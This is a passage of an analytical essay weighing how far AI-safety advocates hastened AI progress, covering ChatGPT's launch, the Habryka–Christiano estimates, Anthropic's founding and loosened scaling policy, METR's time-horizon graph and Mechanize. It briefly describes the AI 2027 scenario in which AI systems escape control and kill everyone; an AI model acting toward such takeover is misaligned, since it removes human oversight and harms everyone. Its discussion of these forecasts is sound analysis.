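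Google announced LaMDA, its conversational model, eighteen months before ChatGPT came out, but let the public try only a few narrow demonstrations. Its managers worried about the company's reputation. Jeff Dean told staff in December 2022 that Google had more to lose from wrong answers than a small start-up, so it had to move more cautiously. A company that earns its money as a trusted source of answers has good reason to be cautious even if it has no fear of superintelligence. LaMDA was also a somewhat different product. According to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-made summary of an interview with Schulman, he described Google's chatbots as characters to talk to for fun, less suited to jobs such as rewriting code.

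Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so it must already have had most of the technology. Bard is therefore only limited evidence that ChatGPT sped up technical progress. ChatGPT seems mainly to have made Google more willing to take a risk, and it led managers to treat chatbots as urgent sooner.

Other companies had already risked releasing language models to the public, with less success. Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, two weeks before ChatGPT, and took it down within days because it made up research. Noam Shazeer, who had wanted Google to train a giant transformer, left in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI. The company opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, and users liked it, but Google did not declare a code red in response. These cases make it likely that somebody would have had a hit with a chatbot in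 2023 without ChatGPT. They also show that releasing a language model to the public was not enough to alarm Google.

### Ten billion dollars

In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023, Oliver Habryka's best guess was that ChatGPT's release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading the UBS figure of 100 million users.

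Paul Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was "totally unreasonable". He asked how much credit that left for GPT-3, GPT-4, good chips, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI. If each got a similar share, he argued, the total would far exceed the investment they were supposed to explain. He also doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion.

In reply, Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and most of the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought annual investment varied by around 50 percent, and that products explained half of the variation. By this estimate, all products together accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that. He thought that share was about right for the biggest AI product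 in years.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so broadly, and said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He also took back part of his objection. The variances of independent causes add up, and each cause's variance is the square of its typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes with typical effects of $10 billion each could produce all of that variation, because 100 × 10² = 100². Each cause would explain only 1 percent of the variance, even though its effect is a tenth of the typical variation.

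The total was still a guess, and another commenter thought it was inflated. He reasoned that if four large companies each invested $50 billion and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have to pay about 55,000 people to work on AI, when each had roughly 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. He guessed $50 billion for all four combined.

The companies' accounts partly support both sides. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, about the same as in 2022, and this included Amazon's warehouses and a lot of ordinary cloud computing. Habryka's upper figure of $400 billion inside large companies was therefore almost certainly too high for that year. But his $10 billion would be a larger share of a smaller total, such as 10 percent of $100 billion.

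The same four companies spent about $230 billion in 2024 and around $400 billion in 2025, and planned to spend much more in 2026. If ChatGPT caused even 4 percent of the increase from 2023 to 2025, it added $10 billion in 2025 alone. Christiano's doubt about the valuation looks weaker too. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* put OpenAI's reported value at $29 billion in early 2023, and by December 2024 The Verge was calling it a $150 billion company. But these figures can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of GPT-4 or any other product that might have set off the same spending a few months later.

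### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 percent increase in total investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He gave no calculation, but a simple one produces similar numbers. At a given year's rate of spending, 2 to 5 percent of that year's investment pays for about 1.0 to 2.6 weeks of work. If spending has tripled by the time AGI is close, the same money pays for only 0.3 to 0.9 weeks.

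A lasting increase in investment has a larger effect. If investment would otherwise double every year, permanently raising it by 2 percent makes it reach each later level 1.5 weeks sooner (ln 1.02 / ln 2 years), and raising it by 5 percent makes it do so 3.7 weeks sooner. Progress depends on more than money, so AGI would move by less than this. Christiano's overall estimate was that AGI would come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

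| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2 to 5 percent, on Habryka's broad total | About $10 billion |
| Effect per dollar, compared with other AI spending | No adjustment | 3 to 5 times as large |
| Chance of a much more intense race | No separate allowance | Small, but with a large effect |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

By the end, Habryka and Christiano hardly disagreed about the $10 billion. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would be aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI investment, which also funds things like self-driving cars. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five to account for this gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of the speedup has to come from a race. For example, a hypothetical 5 percent chance that ChatGPT started a race that brings AGI two years closer would add 5.2 weeks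 to the expected speedup, for a total of about 8 to 15 weeks.

Habryka's multiplier is reasonable because his total covered all AI investment, and investment aimed at AGI was surely a small part of that in 2023. Counting each ChatGPT dollar three to five times has the same effect as comparing $10 billion with a total a third to a fifth as large. His allowance for a race is harder to judge. Google and Microsoft did compete hard for years, as he feared, but their race only counts as an effect of ChatGPT if it would not have started anyway. Habryka also expected that having two giants committed to AI would make regulation much harder. One commenter thought large companies might instead welcome regulation that slowed everybody down and protected their position, and that a sudden wave of disruptive products could make the public support it.

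### The fifteen weeks before GPT-4

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what people thought language models could do and what they could really do. He expected that gap to close sooner or later, probably with GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT.

OpenAI's own staff had expected the same. Greg Brockman wrote a year after the launch that the team had thought the "real moment of excitement" would come with GPT-4, Business Insider reports. Some colleagues wanted to hold ChatGPT back and release it with GPT-4. If they had got their way, the public would probably have got a better chatbot in March 2023, and Google would have declared its code red then.

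If the early release only made everyone react fifteen weeks sooner, it should bring AGI closer by at most about fifteen weeks. On that assumption, Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks requires each week of earlier excitement to bring AGI about a week closer, his lower estimate requires about half a week, and Christiano's range requires 7 to 27 percent of a week. An estimate above fifteen weeks needs another reason, for example that the public would have paid little attention to GPT-4, or that the early start set off a self-reinforcing reaction that a later one would not have.

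Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have drawn little notice. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention. But GPT-4 was much stronger, and it would have been hard to ignore once people could talk to it.

In a forum debate in mid-2023, one participant described two ways excitement might turn into investment. Money and talent might take a certain amount of time to flow into the field after a first shock, so an earlier shock would bring everything forward. Or investment might depend on how impressive the best available system is, so ChatGPT's release date would hardly have mattered as long as GPT-4 came out on the same day. He guessed the truth was in between. He also thought the companies already working on language models had plenty of money and were moving at nearly full speed around the time of ChatGPT's release, and that a later ChatGPT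 would have meant later attention from policymakers too.

His view fits the record of 2023 fairly well. The large companies' total capital spending did not jump that year, and the steep rise came after GPT-4. But managers who started reorganising in December could order chips and hire people a few months earlier than they otherwise would have. If each of the fifteen weeks of earlier excitement brought AGI closer by an eighth to two-fifths of a week, the release sped up AGI by about two to six weeks. Those fractions are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for the release to have sped up AGI by a year.

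### Whose weeks they are

Most of what was new about ChatGPT was not safety work. The team reused an interface that OpenAI had built for a demonstration to Bill Gates. Altman and Schulman chose the release date, and the company decided to make it free. According to a passage from The Atlantic reprinted in Willison (2023), many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened.

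The motives of those who made the decision are less clear. Schulman cared about safety to some extent, as Habryka and Christiano's argument about him showed. In its launch post, OpenAI called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems", a policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from what goes wrong. Someone who sincerely believed in this policy could have wanted an early release for safety reasons. But the policy is also very convenient for a company selling a product, and Altman had previously backed the boldest option without using this justification.

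The clearest safety contribution was RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. Half would be four to eight weeks on his own estimate of the speedup, or one to three weeks if the speedup was two to six weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF, so his figure would be close to zero. Leike's team also helped refine how ChatGPT conversed, and researchers who cared about safety had earlier helped OpenAI build large language models. That earlier work affected when a model like GPT-3.5 could exist, which is separate from the fifteen weeks at issue here.

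### Three to five months for Anthropic

A critic in the same mid-2023 debate also blamed Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, for speeding up AI. He was arguing against the idea that a careful AI company could make the world safer by staying at the frontier. He guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had caused two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared, and had brought timelines forward by three to five months. He based this mainly on his belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. He expected the effect to grow, since each new feature puts pressure on other companies to respond.

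The other participant replied that a product arriving some months early was weak evidence that transformative AI would arrive equally early. The critic said the product's head start was, if anything, a lower bound on the speedup to transformative AI, because earlier investment, talent and demand for chips build on one another. The other participant did not see why, since releases that excite investors would almost inevitably happen at some point before transformative AI, and having several of them three months early should not speed up the whole process by more than three months.

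The critic's estimate depends on almost every assumption being favorable to his case. The obvious alternative to a November release was to launch ChatGPT with GPT-4 in March, so Anthropic can hardly have brought ChatGPT forward by more than about three and a half months unless GPT-4 would also have come later. He offered no evidence about GPT-4's date. If there was a 30 percent chance that Claude was the main reason for the November launch, the expected speedup to ChatGPT's release is 0.3 × 15 weeks, or 4.5 weeks. Using the same fractions as before, that would bring AGI forward by half a week to two weeks.

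Competitive pressure can continue after a launch. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a later forum post, concludes that Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little, though not actually that much". Its argument is that any company has reasons to delay a product with bugs or security holes, but a serious competitor makes it more willing to release the product anyway. This argument does not depend on OpenAI caring about catastrophe. There were few serious competitors in 2022, so one more could matter.

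## Anthropic, safety evaluators and forecasters since 2021

Before Anthropic had released anything, it may have hurried ChatGPT's launch by a few weeks. It had far more opportunity to speed up AI once it had models to sell, and by 2026 it was selling some of the most capable in the world. Its founders gave safety as their reason for starting the company, so their motive is easier to establish than that of OpenAI's founders.

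### Leaving OpenAI

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Karen Hao reports that some of them had complained to board members about Sam Altman. They believed he had let opponents of the Microsoft deal and of GPT-3's release think they could still influence decisions he had already made. Amodei first suggested a new company to Jared Kaplan, then to a small group including Daniela Amodei, his sister, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. Hao thinks the split was about power as well as safety, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed.

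One person who left with him told Hao that they were "on a clock". The scaling laws that Kaplan and other founders had worked out implied that training a leading model would cost more every year, so a group that waited would need far more money to catch up. The founders seem to have intended to compete at the frontier from the beginning.

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time, mainly to do theoretical work. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Christiano (2021) gave what is still a good argument for working on the most advanced models. He thought people might fail to align AI because they did a poor job when time was short, even if the problem turned out not to be very hard, so he wanted strong teams to practise on the best models available. But this argument only justifies a team inside a leading laboratory, and OpenAI still had one under Jan Leike. To justify a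 new laboratory, Anthropic's founders also had to believe that they would handle powerful models better than Altman would.

People worried about AI supplied most of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million round of 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, joined it. According to Remmelt Ellen, Moskovitz invested on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. That was 71 percent of the two rounds combined. Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist and later convicted of fraud, received non-voting shares.

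Ordinary investors might have supplied some of this money instead. Cohere, co-founded by Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer's inventors, raised $125 million in February 2022, mostly from venture capital firms. But four times as much was a lot to invest in a year-old company with no product. After ChatGPT's release, funding was no longer the obstacle. Google invested, and Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Without its safety-motivated investors, Anthropic would probably have been much smaller until 2023, and perhaps about a year behind where it was.

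### The Claude of 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not launch it publicly until March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the same month, the company explained that it had preferred to use the model for safety research. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". henryaj notes that Anthropic gave some outsiders a private preview of Claude before ChatGPT came out.

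Anthropic gave up a real chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT. If it had opened Claude to everyone at the start of July 2022, and people had reacted as they did to ChatGPT, the excitement would have begun about 22 weeks earlier. By the rough conversion used above for ChatGPT, holding Claude back would then have delayed AGI by about three to nine weeks, while hurrying ChatGPT's release sped it up by at most two weeks. Anyone who blames Anthropic for those two weeks should also credit it with the possible delay.

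The credit may be smaller, since the public could have ignored Claude as it ignored OpenAI's chatbot demonstration that year. Anthropic also published more than its later statement suggests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., April 2022) described how the company had trained an assistant with human feedback, and much of the comparison data was released. The company regarded the work as safety research, but a competitor could use it to build a better chatbot.

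### From holding back to leading

Ellen got the impression from Anthropic's early statements that it would not release models much more capable than its rivals'. In *Core Views*, Anthropic described a past decision and a general wish but made no such promise, and it left itself free to release anything once competitors came close.

A month later TechCrunch published details of Anthropic's pitch to investors. The company wanted to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Training it would take about 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3 took. Anthropic also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. A company that believes this has a strong reason to race, however much it cares about safety.

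Anthropic's products were not far ahead of its competitors' at first. In 2023 it offered a model that could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it released a system that could operate a computer by itself, but it worked rather badly. Even Ellen does not consider these major advances on the state of the art. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software with little supervision, and by December it said Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

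In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked one of Anthropic's Claude models level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the end of the month, newer Claude models held the top two places. The table also draws on a Reuters report, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and on several figures from Anthropic. Amodei gave the growth rate, according to the French site Clubic. The figures on code come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and those on research come from its September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

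| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, late September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 56 | Artificial Analysis |
| Annualised revenue, end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Reuters, from one unnamed source |
| Growth of revenue and usage, first quarter of 2026 | about 80-fold at an annual rate | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | low single digits before February 2025, over 80 percent in May 2026 | Anthropic |
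| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1 percent in February 2026, 26 percent in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |

An annualized growth rate of 80-fold means revenue roughly tripled in the quarter. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, so demand was much higher than it had expected.

The figures on research matter most for acceleration and are the hardest to check. A high number helps Anthropic attract investors and supports the company's warnings about how fast AI is moving. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the share of code Claude writes doesn't translate directly into speed. If writing code takes up 30 percent of a research project and Claude does all of it instantly, the project goes about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70 percent takes as long as before.

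By 2026 Anthropic was advancing the frontier in any ordinary sense, but that does not show how much less advanced AI would have been without it. The tie in early September suggests that without Claude the best available model would have been only weeks or a few months behind. But OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for programmers and business customers, and might have moved more slowly without that pressure. OpenAI's progress is also a poor guide to how AI would have developed without safety advocates, because they helped start OpenAI too.

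### Ellen's charge and Anthropic's defence

In an essay that he says is not a balanced analysis, Ellen argues that Anthropic's founders "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists". He accuses them of scaling up GPT at OpenAI while claiming to do it for safety, and then of starting a supposedly cautious company that competed on capabilities. In his view, each of these sped up AI so much that nothing they did afterwards could make up for it. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but gives no figure for Anthropic. He also rejects the idea that using chips early prevents a hardware overhang, because companies that buy more chips cause Nvidia to make more.

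His verdict depends as much on his view of safety research as on his view of acceleration. He thinks neither Anthropic nor its founders' earlier work has produced enough safety progress to justify the acceleration, and he doubts that anyone can control AGI well enough to keep it safe. A reader who thinks better of Anthropic's research could accept his whole account of the acceleration and still reject his conclusion.

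Anthropic's first defence is that safety researchers need access to very capable models, because some dangers and some safety methods appear only in them. Christiano's experience supports this, since the smaller GPT-3 models were too weak for the supervision methods he hoped to test. But the argument supports having access to a leading model more than it supports selling one, and safety researchers could do much of the same work on a model six months behind the best. Anthropic would answer that only sales can pay for training the next model. That is true, but it also means that Anthropic's safety research depends on its success in the race.

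Amodei also argues that a careful company at the front can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because customers, employees and governments come to expect them. This argument can be tested against the history of Anthropic's main safety policy.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels. The company promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had the protections required for their level. Christiano, who had just become a trustee of a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, argued that such policies made a pause more likely if protections weren't ready in time, but he did not think the policies could replace regulation. Oliver Habryka objected to the name because it suggested that a company should keep scaling by default and that it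 clearly could do so responsibly.

Competitors copied the idea. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. They did so partly because the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its 2023 AI summit, but Anthropic's staff had been promoting the idea to British and American officials. ANI reports that in September 2026 Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The race to the top has therefore produced some imitation, mostly of documents and inspections, but none of these examples shows that a competitor trained its models more slowly because of Anthropic.

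Anthropic meanwhile loosened its own commitments. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without publicly defining the fourth level. When asked about this, a spokesperson called the original policy outdated. Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the third level's security had to protect every model up to the threshold of the fourth. Some of those models might be able to do a junior researcher's job, and a less careful developer that stole one could use it to speed up its own research.

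Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Christiano's case for the policy had depended partly on the promise to pause.

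The change has some logic. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI was a month behind, it would delay progress at the frontier by about a month and lose customers, staff and any influence over what came next. But the new rule requires a company to stop only if it has a significant lead. If three companies followed it and each was a month from the next, none would have to stop, even if all three agreed that their models were unsafe. The old promise could have slowed the field if other companies had adopted it too. Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026, so it had not entirely ruled out stopping.

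Regulation would solve this problem by binding everyone, but Anthropic's record of supporting it is mixed. In 2024 the company opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, partly because the state could have sued companies for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic also argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to write them into law. Ellen replied that the company could have adopted risk management methods long established in other industries. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor cautiously supporting it, but the governor vetoed it. One might have expected a careful leader that wanted to raise standards for everyone to support the original, stronger bill.

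### A graph of how fast AI is improving

Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, runs METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR doesn't build leading models. Its best-known result is a graph of "time horizons". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

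Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour and an invented *β* of 0.6 would succeed at 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks.

In a 2025 interview, *The most important graph in AI right now*, Barnes's hosts said the time horizon of the best models was about an hour and was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, models would reach a working month of 167 hours in a little over four years. By January 2026 METR had found faster growth. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would cut the time to reach a working month to less than two years.

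Such a graph could speed up AI in the same way as Kaplan's scaling laws, by giving a manager or investor a simple reason to expect a return on more spending. It may be more persuasive, because most people understand a day's work better than a prediction error. Anthropic extended the trend in *When AI builds itself*, writing that in 2027 AI might do tasks that take a person weeks.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, warned in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* against reading this much into the measure. The tasks are self-contained, while people usually need to work with others on jobs that last for months. METR also had no tasks that required several exchanges with a human, so a company could not infer from a three-year horizon whether it could replace an employee for three years. In May 2026, METR said that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

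Barnes does not want AI to go faster. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes her opinion that any "reasonable" civilisation would be developing AI much more slowly and carefully. She also complained that METR lacked the resources to keep up with the companies. The graph may still affect investors, regardless of what she intended.

The effect is probably small. When METR published the graph in March 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars that year. Companies also had many other tests, including some they could use as training targets. If METR's graph had raised investment in AI by 1 percent for a year, the extra money would have paid for about half a week of the field's work. Even that seems too high an estimate, and any caution the graph encouraged among officials would reduce the net effect.

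### Warnings that read like plans

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extended past trends in computing power and algorithms. He thought each was multiplying the effective computation behind the best models by about three every year, for a combined factor of about ten. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that it could then automate AI research and lead quickly to superintelligence. He warned that AI companies protected their secrets badly and that controlling such systems was an unsolved problem. He urged the United States to stay ahead of China, with a government project if necessary.

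Aschenbrenner's essay is more likely than METR's graph to have sped up AI, because in it he advised officials to stay ahead and argued that slowing down is dangerous. He also started an investment fund to profit from the growth he predicted. Still, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were already making huge investments, and American politicians had worried about Chinese AI for years. Nobody has identified a decision that went differently because of the essay. At most, it probably gave people who already wanted to race a better argument for it.

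*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is closer to a pure warning. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to speed up its research while China steals one of its models. In one ending the company carries on and the AIs kill everyone, and in the other it slows down in time to keep control. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

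The companies did not need Kokotajlo and his colleagues to tell them that the way to get ahead was to automate AI research first, though a critic might still complain that the group described this in detail. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better ones and start an "intelligence explosion". By 2025 the leading laboratories were already training models to write code and run experiments.

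### From forecasting to automation

Mechanize is a clearer case of acceleration, but it is less clear that safety advocates caused it. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left the forecasting group Epoch to start the company in April 2025. It builds simulated work environments and tests for training AI models, and eventually aims to automate all work. It soon concentrated on software engineering. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize was working with Anthropic, citing two unnamed sources.

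Besiroglu and Erdil had helped write the study by Ho and colleagues that measured the transformer's contribution to language models. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch several million dollars, largely because it wanted good forecasts of a dangerous technology. So a safety funder had paid the founders for years to learn how AI progress works, and they used that knowledge to speed it up.

The founders did not start Mechanize for the sake of safety. Barnett has argued that faster AI will bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive now, and that it won't predictably cause enough long-term harm to outweigh them. He also thinks that automating software engineering is unlikely to set off an explosion in AI research. The founders did not expect AGI especially soon either. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that in a discussion recorded while they were still at Epoch, Erdil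 expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15.

Some effective altruists concluded that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire. Others pointed out that a group that employs only people who expect AGI soon and fear it will produce forecasts that match those beliefs. One reader suggested looking for people who expect AGI to arrive late but still don't want to speed it up, which would help only if enough such people apply.

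Mechanize has probably sped up AI only slightly so far. Several other companies were selling training tasks to AI laboratories by 2025, and the laboratories built their own. Mechanize would have to be much better than all of them at this work to bring AGI forward by more than a few days or weeks. Its three founders were skilled researchers with a strong interest in AI, so without Epoch they might well have joined a leading laboratory.

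### Who supplies the belief now

Safety advocates may have sped up AI more by taking AGI seriously before others did than through any particular invention. Matthews recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he dismissed the subject in 2015 partly because few people outside a small community took it seriously. A commenter on the essay's forum version thought AI would have developed in much the same way without that community, since customers would have demanded controllable systems anyway. This may be true of methods like RLHF, but it doesn't explain who would have started laboratories to build AGI when most researchers considered the goal absurd.

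In July 2026, two people argued on Nikola Jurkovic's forum page about how much this early belief still matters. Jurkovic co-wrote METR's 2025 paper on time horizons. He was probably one of the two, since only he can start discussions there and the writer refers back to his own earlier argument. The other person took a position close to Richard Ngo's.

The first writer accepted that safety people had sped up AI. He argued that they had done a small share of all capabilities work but a much larger share of the work done by people who believed in AGI, and so had helped create the laboratories. Now that belief in AGI is common, he expected each additional person who joins the field because of safety concerns to speed it up much less.

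Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 believe in AGI, and 25 of those came to believe in it through worries about safety. The 25 are 2.5 percent of the field but half of the believers. If the number of believers later grows to 500, the same 25 are only 5 percent of them. If only believers start AGI laboratories, the influence of the 25 has fallen by 90 percent.

His opponent denied that these later believers are equivalent to the early ones. In his view, most researchers now talk about AGI because it has become respectable, while people who think independently still work out what to build next. He gave the example of Anthropic, whose staff took the idea of AI improving itself more seriously than most people at OpenAI and DeepMind did. He thought this had helped the company catch up from far behind. He also insisted that founding a laboratory counts as work on capabilities. If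 so, safety people did a very significant share of that work over the previous decade.

He is right to count the founding of laboratories, which is the largest effect that safety advocates may have had. But the total should include only the part of OpenAI's output that depended on its safety-motivated founders, because Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever and most of OpenAI's later employees had other reasons for their work.

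His claim about Anthropic is weaker. The company's emphasis on AI that does AI research could explain its rise, but so could its early bet on programming tools and the billions Amazon and Google invested. The idea was also less unusual by then than he suggests. In October 2025, Altman had announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The first writer supported his account of the past with a prediction that Barnes made during Christiano's *AMA* in 2021. Christiano wrote there that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, "I'd be a small part of that effort". He thought he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if the field moved faster, so he felt comfortable with the balance. He also listed ways his research might prove harmful, and ranked last the possibility that alignment methods would hasten dangerous AI.

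One commenter, almost certainly Barnes, questioned the word "small", arguing that if safety people were broadly right about AI, they were also right about some important things that the rest of the field had wrong, and so might contribute as much as a far larger group of ordinary researchers. The commenter thought that Christiano's overall point still stood and didn't estimate how much faster AI would go, so the comment was more a caution about his arithmetic than a forecast. Anthropic's rise fits the argument well, but so does GPT-3, which already existed when the comment appeared.

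The opponent used the citation against Barnes, saying she now makes a similar mistake by underestimating how much METR speeds up AI. He gave no figure or mechanism in that exchange. Her 2021 argument gives him some support, because METR's graph could persuade people on exactly the points where they had been wrong about AI. But far fewer investors needed persuading by 2025.

Companies with little connection to the safety community offer a partial test of the disagreement. In July 2026 henryaj described a new Chinese model that anyone can download as nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the price. Its developers evidently did not need a staff of safety-motivated researchers to get close to the frontier. But they could imitate Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, so their success is better evidence of how quickly others can follow than of who would have gone first.

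## Comparing the estimates and the alternative histories

The table lists the published guesses at the acceleration, from the smallest to the largest.

| Who and when | What they remove from history | What comes later | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, note added to his 2023 essay | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | Powerful AI | Perhaps a few days |
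| Christiano, early 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Oliver Habryka, early 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A critic of Anthropic, mid-2023 | Anthropic, over the previous nine months | AI timelines in general | 3 to 5 months |
| A forum commenter, 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | AI progress as it stood in 2025 | 6 months to a year |
| Remmelt Ellen, 2025 | OpenAI | A ChatGPT-like product | At least a few years |

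Adding these figures would count some effects twice. Without OpenAI there would be no ChatGPT, and Christiano would have done his language model work elsewhere or not at all, so Ellen's estimate of years includes most of what Habryka and Christiano were estimating. The critic of Anthropic based his estimate of months mainly on his belief that the company had hurried ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it overlaps with Habryka's estimate of weeks.

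Ranking the estimates doesn't work either. Habryka's figure is far larger than Christiano's few days, but OpenAI credited nearly 90 people with ChatGPT. Splitting 8 to 16 weeks evenly among them gives each person about 0.6 to 1.2 days, which is less than Christiano blames himself for. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Ellen's figure is for a product, and a three-year delay to a product might delay AGI by much less.

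The accounts may differ most in what each person assumes would have replaced the missing cause. Christiano expected other researchers to do much of what he did. The commenter imagines a history in which nobody takes over from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but keeps Google, Moore's law and popular writers such as Ray Kurzweil, who were already predicting human-level computers. Ellen assumes that the managers of Google and Facebook would have stayed as hesitant as they were before ChatGPT.

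The rivals' record suggests a delay of one to two years for a model like GPT-3, so Ellen's guess looks high. He adds that OpenAI was losing money on expensive researchers and unprofitable projects, and might have collapsed if it had not scaled up GPT. If so, OpenAI was fragile, but that is little evidence of how long Google would have taken.

### The hardware overhang argument

Many of those who scaled up language models at OpenAI argued that starting early was safer. Chips improve every year whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If nobody does so for several years, the computing power that a company could buy keeps growing, and the first company to try can go from small models to enormous ones very quickly. Starting early uses the hardware as it appears, so each step is smaller and people have longer to study the systems in between.

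Christiano recalled that this was a common argument and motivation in OpenAI's early days. Looking back, he thought the effect was real and guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had been progressing more slowly five years earlier. He does not deny that early scaling brought AI forward, but he thinks a steadier rise was worth more than the lost time.

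Sam Altman applied the overhang argument to the future in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023). He considered whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the "takeoff" from the first such systems to much stronger ones would be slow or fast. He thought soon and slow was the safest combination, because early AGI would leave a smaller overhang and might make coordination easier. But he later tried to persuade the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in chip production, though someone who fears a surplus of computing power should hesitate to add to it. Altman could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang, but they still speed up AI progress.

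Invented numbers make the argument easier to judge. Suppose that a company spends $5 million on a large language model in January 2020. Spending on the largest model then triples every year, and chips do a third more computation per dollar every year, so the largest model uses four times as much computation each year. After five years it uses 4⁵, or 1,024, times as much as the first.

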